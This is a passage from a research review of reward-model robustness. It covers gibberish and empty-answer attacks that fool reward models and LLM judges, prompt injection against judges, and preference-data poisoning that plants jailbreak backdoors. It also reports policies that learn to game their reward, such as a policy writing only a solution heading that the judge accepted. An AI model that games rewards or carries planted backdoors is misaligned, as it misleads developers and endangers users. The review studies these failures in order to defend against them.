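Successful attacks also provide training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired adversarial responses with ordinary responses of above-average score, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs led to worse policies, which they attributed to a lack of variety among the adversarial responses.

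Nobody checks these labels, so their quality depends on the attack's success rate. The lack of checking hardly matters when the attack almost always works, as it did in the simulation. But annotators found a success rate of 79% for the largest target, and at that rate about one new pair in five would have a doubtful label.

On real preference data, policies trained against the hardened reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. The paper's introduction gives the figure as three times. In the simulation, the method raised the peak gold score only a little, and its main benefit was that the score declined less afterwards. A developer who could stop every run at its peak would therefore gain little from the method, but developers can't see where the peak is.

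The reward model trained with Adv-RM lost no accuracy on RewardBench, scoring 84.0% against 83.3% for the conventionally trained model. But two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the total computing time for training the reward model and the policy, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The training runs were also short by commercial standards, since a policy trained against the conventional reward model did best at about 80 steps.

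A reward model that withstands Adv-RM has been tested against one kind of search, with one other reward model as the check. If both reward models overrate the same bad response, the attack is not rewarded for producing it, a limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The search can also fail because reinforcement learning got stuck, even when the reward model still has errors to find. The retrained reward models might still fail against an attack that searches for different responses.

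### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for high-scoring responses among meaningless strings, because these can be recognised as bad answers without a second reward model. Their method, TOMPA, applies a fixed substitution to every token that a policy writes, which turns readable sentences into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write text that scores well after the substitution. The attack needs the reward model's scores but not its weights.

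Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutions, one that decodes the policy's tokens with a different model's vocabulary and one that shuffles the vocabulary at random. Their main target, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. They repeated the attack on another Skywork reward model, built on Qwen. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

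| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| TOMPA, different vocabulary | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 26.3-point gap between +43.78 and +17.48 implies that an annotator would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish about four times in a trillion. The loss function allows a gap this large because it doesn't limit scores for responses outside the training data.

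Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models did not give nonsense high scores in general. With the shuffled vocabulary, the policy's initial output averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, and only 9 of 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer. The search found a very unusual kind of nonsense, which consisted of repeated fragments of code and words from several languages.

The scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues scored truncated responses from the different-vocabulary attack. The average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about +7 to above +30 by the full 2,048 tokens. A developer who limited responses to 1,500 tokens would have blocked these texts, but the policy had trained at the full length, and a search under a tighter limit might find others.

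Kwa and colleagues searched for Starling's highest-scoring inputs and found nothing so extreme. The two scales are not comparable, and the reward models differ in age and training. Finding no extreme scores in one search of one reward model is weak evidence that others have none.

### Whether ordinary training would reach such text

Zhang and colleagues ran their search without a KL penalty. The closed-form optimum from the theory section suggests what a penalty would do. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish text a probability of one in a million. The text's log-probability is then about −28,300. An advantage of 26.3 points multiplies the text's weight by exp(26.3/β), which offsets this low probability only if β is below about 0.0009. Repetitive text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so one in a million is probably too low an average. With an average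 of one in ten, the threshold would be about 0.006.

If the developer used the scores without rescaling them, a KL coefficient of 0.01 would rule out this text under either assumption, while the 0.001 that StepFun reported would rule it out under only one. The objective that Z.ai described for agent tasks has no KL term. The penalty therefore protects some developers, but others get little or no protection from it.

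Besides lacking a penalty, TOMPA differs from ordinary training in its starting point. Its substitution made the policy produce gibberish from the first step, so reinforcement learning had plenty of it to select from. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers and would have to produce high-scoring gibberish by chance before training could reinforce it. The over-optimised policies of Bukharin and colleagues did not produce such gibberish. TOMPA shows that the reward model makes enormous errors, but not that a normal training run would find them.

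The result matters more when a reward model scores text that someone else has written. Developers use reward models to select training data, for instance, and anyone who can download the reward model can search for text it will rate highly, with no KL penalty to limit the search. Reserved markers and long repeated strings are easy to filter out, but Zhang and colleagues left testing defences to future work.

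### Empty answers that judges mark as correct

Ordinary training can reach a short, empty answer much more easily than 2,000 tokens of gibberish. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a generative reward model. The reward model received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and classified whether the response matched the reference.

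During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only the same short heading, of the kind that normally comes before a worked solution. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

This run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but it was too weak to help. Suppose that the starting policy writes only the heading in one of every 10,000 responses. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence from it of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so the penalty is only 0.09 points. An accepted answer receives a full point before the rewards are normalised. The heading was also easy to discover, because many real solutions begin with it.

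The team then tested ten content-free responses on a range of judges. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were phrases in several languages that announce a solution without giving one. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table compares the judges' false positive rates with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a public collection of answers with human labels.

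| Judge | Average false positives (%) | Worst case (%) | VerifyBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.30 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.00 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.70 |
| Multi-sub RM 7B (trained as a judge) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.00 |
| Master-RM 7B (hardened) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 |
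| Master-RM 32B (hardened) | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.15 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicts how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5 72B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The rates also varied by subject, with Claude 4 Sonnet accepting fewer than 1% of the empty answers on one general dataset and 28% on competition mathematics. All these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

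Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They tested this by leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. For Qwen2.5 72B, the false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder mathematics dataset. This result fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because removing the question also changes the task in other ways. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

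Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably lower the false positive rate. When judges wrote out their reasoning five times and the majority verdict was used, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. An automatic search for sentences similar to the ten responses found new ones that also worked, and GPT-4o accepted one of them for half of the grade-school problems.

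Besides using content-free answers, an attacker can influence a generative reward model by hiding an instruction in the response, because the model follows instructions. This technique is called prompt injection. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, lists a 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues that uses prompt injection to make a judge pick the attacker's response.

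### What hardened the judge

Zhao and colleagues trained their two hardened judges, the Master-RM models, on 180,000 examples. Of these, 160,000 were labelled answers that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. To make the rest, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write solutions to 20,000 of the same questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as incorrect. None of the ten test responses appeared among them.

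Most of the drop in false positives in the table came from training on the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM 7B both started from Qwen2.5 7B, which accepted 12.6% of the empty answers. Training on the original examples alone reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the 20,000 fragments reduced it to 0.1%. The fragments made the most difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Part of the difference from the untrained model may also come from the prompt, since the trained judges used a different one.

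The extra training reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Compared with Multi-sub RM, Master-RM 7B scored 0.55 percentage points lower on VerifyBench and 1.9 points higher on the benchmark's harder version. The two models' agreement with human verdicts was practically the same.

However, Zhao and colleagues had found the ten test responses by studying other judges, and they did not report training a policy against Master-RM. A new policy might find different empty phrases, perhaps ones that normally come at the end of a solution instead of the beginning. The team mentions phrases that signal self-checking or a change of approach as a subject for future study. The original problem was discovered when a training run collapsed, so training a new policy against Master-RM would be the natural test of the remedy.

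### Good responses with low scores

All these attacks look for bad responses with high scores. A reward model can also give a good response a low score, which does less dramatic damage because the policy only learns to avoid something useful. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for both kinds of error with a method called REFORM.

A response counts as good or bad depending on which policy wrote it. A policy trained on the preference data should write good responses, and one trained on the same data with every label reversed should write bad ones. At each step, the search looks at the policy's five most likely next tokens and favours the one that pushes the score in the wrong direction, which is up for a bad response and down for a good one. Restricting the choice to likely tokens is meant to keep the text readable and its quality unchanged.

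The restriction does not always work. Several published examples of good responses with low scores refuse harmful requests but are full of misspellings and stray capital letters. A reward model for general quality should score these lower. The low scores are errors only if responses are judged on harmlessness alone, which is roughly how Pathmanathan and Huang evaluated them.

They applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence the reward model. They say they kept only the variants that reversed the ranking. Yet the datasets grew by almost exactly 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs in one case, which is two variants for every selected pair. Either every search succeeded or they did not apply the filter as described. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with their remark that the search for bad responses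 with high scores had incomplete coverage.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model trained from scratch on the enlarged data was slightly less accurate than the original model. On 512 test pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69%, a difference of three pairs. On 512 pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, it fell from 68.75% to 67.01%, or about nine pairs. The model was much less accurate when Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the original on the new pairs alone. Its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

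In return, the reward model became more robust on average to four prepared alterations (padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalised harmful words), although capitalisation was a partial exception. It also did better than a reward model trained with RRM, which used about seven times as much data. Policies trained or selected with the new reward model were about as harmless as before, or slightly more so. These tests are more like the hand-made alterations of Wu and colleagues than like an attack. They show that examples found by search can improve robustness to other kinds of changes, but they do not show whether the same search would still work against the new reward model.

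### Which adversarial training transfers

Each of these defences trains on examples produced by one attack, and most of the teams tested mainly against that attack or a few fixed inputs. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) examined how far the protection extends by comparing several kinds of adversarial training on reward models and on two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers and rerankers, which score passages for their relevance to a query. All three kinds of model give a text a score, which an attacker can try to raise in the same ways.

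The reward model experiments used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. Before the attacks, every model compared ranked the responses to these prompts correctly. Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one.

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- Gradient-guided edits use the reward model's weights to pick the token changes that should raise the score most.
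- Plausible edits replace words with ones that another language model considers likely in that place.

A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and counts as a success if the score rises at all. The editing attacks test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates per response.

Most of the defences use the same idea. During training, the team alters a response y to get a damaged version ỹ and adds a penalty whenever the damage raises the score:

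$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty applies to any difference in score, but this one allows the score to fall, as it should when an edit makes a response worse. Tamber and colleagues also tested a paraphrase penalty and PGD, a method that shifts the internal vectors representing the words instead of changing the words.

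The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. For the editing attacks, it gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. The last column is the average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Plausible edits | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
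|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
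| All except paraphrases | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training on simple edits also made gradient-guided attacks harder, and vice versa. Training on inserted sentences protected against edits better than PGD training did, but training on edits gave little protection against inserted sentences. Paraphrase training transferred worst and reduced accuracy the most. Combined training was about the best defence in every column and reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

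Whether training against one attack protected against others also depended on what the model was for. Training on inserted sentences helped reward models resist both simple and gradient-guided edits, but it made rerankers slightly more vulnerable to both. A defence that works for one kind of scoring model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

Plausible edits succeeded at least 96% of the time against every defence, though training raised the average number of steps needed from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues also found that reward models look much more robust when the search budget is smaller, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The test assumes that an edited bad response is still bad. That is a safe assumption for scrambled characters, but dozens of plausible word changes might occasionally correct the mistake that made the response worse.

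The team then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with a KL penalty. Policies trained against the hardened reward models stayed closer to the starting model, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred them more often than policies trained against the standard reward model. With the medium-strength reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.02, it preferred the hardened version's policy in 46.1% of comparisons and the standard version's in 39.9%. With a coefficient of 0.01, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%.

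These differences are statistically significant but small, and the lead was smaller with the weaker penalty. If the hardened reward models helped only by preventing over-optimisation, they should have helped more with the weaker penalty, which gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors. The policies also ended at different distances from the starting model, so some of the advantage might have come from stopping the standard runs earlier. A reward model with even stronger adversarial training predicted held-out preferences worse than the standard one, but the judge still preferred its policies. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, too, the reward model that predicted preferences better did not train the better policy.

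## Tampering with the preference data

An attacker who can influence the training data can plant an error in a reward model instead of searching for an existing one. Many strangers have a chance to do this, because developers buy labels from contractors, download public datasets and collect ratings from users. The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, come from votes on Reddit.

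Dishonest labels are also hard to spot. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that honest annotators often disagree and that safety datasets are supposed to contain harmful prompts and responses, so an odd label or a harmful prompt is not enough to identify an attacker.

### How a few labels can outweigh the rest

Reversing preference labels at random has little effect. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. If an attacker reverses 5% of all labels at random, A's share of the preferences falls to 77%, and the best-fitting score gap between the two responses falls from 1.39 to 1.21. A stays ahead until the attacker has reversed half the labels.

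The attacker does much better by concentrating on prompts that contain a rare word. If no honest annotator uses the word, the attacker supplies every label for these prompts, however small their share of the dataset. The reward model can then learn the attacker's preferences for these prompts and honest annotators' preferences for all others. Researchers call the word a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

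Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse the effect of reversing a label. Their main results concern DPO, but the same identity holds for a reward model that is linear in fixed features. The Bradley-Terry loss has a slope of −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the score gap Δ. Reversing the label changes the slope to σ(Δ), and the difference is

$$\sigma(\Delta)+\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)=1$$

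The difference is 1 whatever scores the reward model currently gives. Each reversed label therefore shifts the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, by the same vector throughout training. If every feature vector has length at most 1, this shift has length at most 2. Training ends at the attacker's chosen weights only if the shifts cancel the gradient of the honest data at those weights, so the number of reversed labels must be at least half the length of that gradient.

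The honest gradient is a sum over all pairs, so twice as much data of the same kind requires twice as many reversed labels for the same effect. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for attackers who add new pairs instead of reversing labels. This is a good reason to measure tampering as a share of the dataset. It also suggests why triggers require few tampered pairs, since honest pairs without the trigger produce almost no gradient against a change that affects only prompts with it. The identity is only approximate for real reward models, because their features change during training.

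### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They altered part of a set of about 42,500 safety comparisons from Anthropic, trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it, and then trained policies with PPO.

Altering 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On test prompts with the secret word, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in only 42.5% of pairs, down from 73.3%. With 5% altered, the figure fell to 28.2%. The same model ranked 74% of the pairs correctly without the word, so a complete reversal would give about 26%, close to the observed result.

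A backdoor that worked on harmful prompts in general appeared in the policy only when 5% of the pairs were altered, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. Policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same share.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates tampering because it has to tolerate noisy labels anyway, but such tolerance should have protected the reward model too. A better explanation for the policy's greater resistance is that training rarely rewards it for harmful responses to the trigger. The exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum applies to each prompt separately, so a policy trained to completion would follow the corrupted scores however rare the trigger was. Actual training stops well before that. With 0.5% of the data altered, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the policy must also write a harmful response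 before the reward model can reinforce it.

Longer training helped the attack. With 3% of the pairs altered, one pass of PPO over the prompts produced no general backdoor, but two passes did. This backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the policy had seen more prompts with the trigger. This may be because the reward model was less thoroughly corrupted at 3%.

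Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied an attacker who adds pairs to a public dataset so that the policy will praise or criticise a company or group. They tested six targets, each with positive and negative sentiment, on two datasets, for 24 cases in total. The added pairs amounted to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. The policy went through three rounds of training, each on the best of 32 responses per prompt. The attack succeeded in 18 cases. In ten of the twelve cases with positive sentiment, at least 95% of the final responses mentioned the target favourably, often when the target had nothing to do with the question.

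Selection amplifies a planted preference just as it amplified the rare bad responses in the section on theory. If the reward model picks a response with the favoured mention whenever the sample of 32 contains one, a single round raises the share of such responses from 5.3% to 82%, but a share of 0.1% rises to only 3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if the policy produced the favoured mention more than 5.3% of the time before selection began. The attacker had also altered the data used to fine-tune the policy before selection, which made the mentions more common. Rando and Tramèr report that their attack works even if the fine-tuning data are clean, probably because a language model without safety training readily writes harmful answers but seldom mentions a particular company.

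A small change in the reward model can also have a large effect on the policy. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumed an attacker who can only reverse existing labels and wants longer answers, which cost users more. This attacker could see the whole dataset and choose which labels to reverse, an advantage a single annotator would not have. Reversing 5% of the labels raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer response higher from 41.5% to 50.2%, so it still had no overall preference for length. Yet the policy's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens.

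### Direct training and broader triggers

DPO has no separate reward model for an attacker to corrupt first. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that altering 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt policies trained with DPO. PPO required at least 4%, slightly below Rando and Tramèr's figure. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that reversed 0.3% of labels and got past conventional defences.

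These low figures don't hold for every model and goal. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), tampering with 10% of the preference pairs used for DPO made a Pythia model express the planted negative opinion of AI in 30% of test cases, and a Qwen model in only 7%. Both rates were lower than the models' rankings of the planted responses suggested. So a model can learn to rank a response higher without learning to write it often, even when the same network does both.

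Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that larger ones were not always more resistant to tampering. The effect of tampering had a log-linear relationship with the share of altered data, so it grew smoothly instead of appearing at a fixed threshold. It also extended to triggers that were not in the altered data.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack built around this kind of generalisation. The trigger is a violent request made in an angry tone, so the attacker needs no secret word and an ordinary user could set it off by accident. After DPO training with 1% of the data altered, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with angry phrases it had not seen in training. With 10% altered, it did so for 85.6%.

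These percentages overstate the effect of the tampering, because the models were not very safe to begin with. A model trained with a fixed secret word instead of angry phrases gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same kind of requests at 1%. If angry requests get harmful answers about that often without their own backdoor, the attack added about 24 percentage points. The test of normal behaviour supports this. Only 50 of its 200 prompts were violent requests without a trigger, and about 47 of the responses were harmful. If most of these 47 were answers to the violent requests, a trigger was hardly needed to get harmful answers.

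The attack also worked with PPO when 1% of the preference data was poisoned. In two smaller models, the rate of harmful answers was 15 and 22 points higher than with the fixed-word attack. Rando and Tramèr had needed 5%, but they wanted a backdoor for every kind of harmful request. Their attack on the single topic of murder succeeded at 3%. The results suggest that narrower backdoors need less poisoned data, but the models and measures differ too much to say exactly how much less.

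### What held-out accuracy reveals

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. The table compares this accuracy with results from tests for the planted preference, before and after tampering.

| Experiment | Data altered | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Targeted test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 0.5% | 73.1 → 74.5 | Safer response ranked higher despite trigger: 73.3 → 42.5 |
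| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 5% | 73.1 → 74.4 | Same test: 73.3 → 28.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 69.9 → 69.0 | Longer response ranked higher: 41.5 → 50.2 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 1% | 72.6 → 72.7 | Planted response beats the original best: 64.7 → 89.8 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 4.6% | 71.8 → 71.8 | Same test: 22.2 → 87.8 |

Ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in every case, and sometimes it rose. A developer would have noticed nothing.

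A test set drawn from the tampered data would be no better. If the attacker had tampered with 5% of its pairs, Rando and Tramèr's reward model would agree with about 72% of the attacker's labels and 74% of the honest ones, so its overall accuracy would be about 74%.

Breaking accuracy down by prompt type can help reveal tampering if the trigger is common. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on these questions but stayed at about 70% on the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts begin with "How", so overall accuracy would fall by less than 2.5 points. A developer who compared accuracy across question types would have a good chance of noticing the drop, but could not run the same comparison for a secret word without knowing it.

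### Filters and their error rates

Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. Before this filtering, the poisoned policy wrote longer answers than the clean one for 73.1% of prompts. Filtering reduced this to 65.3% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. High loss is a poor sign of tampering because a reward model that has learned the planted preference fits the tampered pairs well, while honest but unusual judgements keep a high loss.

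*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports error rates for detectors of tampered pairs in preference data for image-generation reward models. The best detector caught 8.6% of tampered pairs when set to wrongly flag 5% of honest pairs, and 3% when set to wrongly flag 1%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 1,000 of them tampered with, filtering at the 5% setting would discard 4,950 honest pairs and leave 914 tampered ones. Detectors for text may do better or worse.

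Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 10% tampered data. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 75.8% of violent requests with new angry phrases. Five of the defences left this rate between 70.5% and 75.2%. The sixth, WAG, which merges the weights of several models, reduced it to 53.2%, which they call only marginally effective. But a model with the fixed-word backdoor gave harmful answers to 41.5% of such requests, and with that as the baseline, WAG removed about two thirds of the attack's effect.

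GPT-5.2 also inspected the data. It detected more tampered examples and raised fewer false alarms when it was given more information about the attack. In the best-informed test, it was told which emotion the attacker had chosen and what the phrases looked like, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

Using separate data sources for different stages of training may work better than filtering. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's responses, it rarely picked the planted ones until they made up most of the sample. This defence requires preference data that the attacker has not tampered with, and it would not stop an attack that works through the reward model alone.

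### Public datasets and reward models

Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues all used Anthropic's public preference data, which shows how widely one dataset can spread. An attacker who altered a popular dataset at its source would affect every team that later trained on it. Someone who publishes their own dataset controls all of its labels, so the share of a developer's training data they control depends only on how much of that dataset the developer uses.

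A public reward model is harder to check than a public dataset, because its users may receive only the weights. It can also pass on a planted preference when developers use it to label new pairs or select training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) studies how to detect backdoors without access to the training data, but in language models generally rather than reward models. Some of its poisoned models could be detected by their unusual results on truthfulness tests, and some became easier to jailbreak in general. Audits can also look for planted biases in a finished model (see the section on benchmarks and audits).

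Data poisoning is still a risk when a verifier replaces the reward model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a jailbreak trigger during training with verifiable rewards.

In all these experiments, the researchers tampered with their own copies of the data. The results show that the attacks are feasible, but they do not document anyone corrupting a deployed model this way. How hard an attack is in practice also depends on the attacker's position. Rando and Tramèr doubt that a dishonest annotator could supply 5% of a developer's comparisons, which in their dataset would be about 2,100 pairs. The publisher of a dataset that makes up a twentieth of the training mix could tamper with 5% without any further access.

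## Trials of ensembles, uncertainty penalties and limits on optimisation

Filtering the data and training on attacks do not remove all of a reward model's errors, so developers also need ways to train a policy against a reward model that is still wrong in places. They can combine several reward models, lower a response's score when that score is uncertain, optimise the policy less, or collect new labels as the policy changes.

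### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Developers usually train the members on the same preference data with different random seeds, hoping that each makes different mistakes. A rule then combines their scores into one. The mean rule averages the scores, the worst-case rule takes the lowest, and the mean-minus-deviation rule subtracts their standard deviation from their average. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical responses scored by three reward models.

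| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 2.6, 1.6, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 6.0, 0.0, −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −1.18 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.02 |

If a sample contains only the first three responses, the mean rule picks the bad answer, because one very large error outweighs two sensible scores. The other two rules reject it, but choose the ordinary answer over the excellent one. If the sample includes the fourth response, every rule picks it.

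*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant from earlier studies that subtracts γ times the variance. This variant picks the excellent answer from the first three responses for any γ between about 0.03 and 0.93, but a developer can't work out that range without already knowing which answer is excellent.

The members' scores also have to be comparable. Bradley-Terry training does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so one member may score all answers to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. The worst-case rule would then use only that member's scores. The mean rule would still rank the answers the same way, since every answer's mean falls by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that putting each member's scores on a common scale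 across all prompts does not remove these differences.

In the best-known trials, from 2023, Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models with different seeds and penalised responses on which the models' scores varied. Both teams found that ensembles often reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training, rather than only during it. However, all members still shared some kinds of failure, which policies could exploit. Bukharin and colleagues conclude from five such studies, including these two, that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

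Ensembles work better when their members differ from early in training, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their backbone. Members that share a backbone and a dataset start with the same associations and have the same gaps in their data, and changing the fine-tuning seed does not fix either problem.

Ensembles also use a lot of memory, because the developer has to keep every member loaded while training the policy. Larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, so the memory for five small ones might be better used for a single large one. Some teams save memory by training small add-on modules for one shared model instead of separate members, but as Zhang, Ton and colleagues note, every module still has to score every response.

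### Errors that all members share

How much an ensemble helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. If J members have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging ten ensemble members with independent errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single member's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance only to 0.55 of a single member's, equivalent to about 1.8 independent members. Adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.5.

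Afrin and Shihab connect this formula to best-of-n. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's error, or more generally a bound on how widely the error spreads. If the errors have thin tails, and if one leaves out any offset that affects all answers to a prompt equally, the ensemble overrates the response it selects by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

on average. With 1,000 samples and σ = 1, the limit is 3.7 for a single reward model, 1.2 for ten members with independent errors and 2.8 for ten members with a correlation of 0.5. The correlated ensemble reaches the single model's limit of 3.7 at about 285,000 samples. By this measure, adding correlated members postpones the problem a long way but does not remove it, which agrees with the trials.

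The same limit holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given the search's results so far. Reinforcement learning is likely to violate this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that have scored well. If all ensemble members overrate some kind of response, the policy will produce more and more of it.

Developers cannot detect a shared error by checking whether the members disagree. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of J members, and each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent. The variance of the ensemble's error is then Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The average disagreement between members, measured as the variance of their scores, is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c. The table compares two ensembles of five members with the same total error per member.

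| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Ensemble A looks more trustworthy because its members nearly always agree, but its error variance is more than three times as large.

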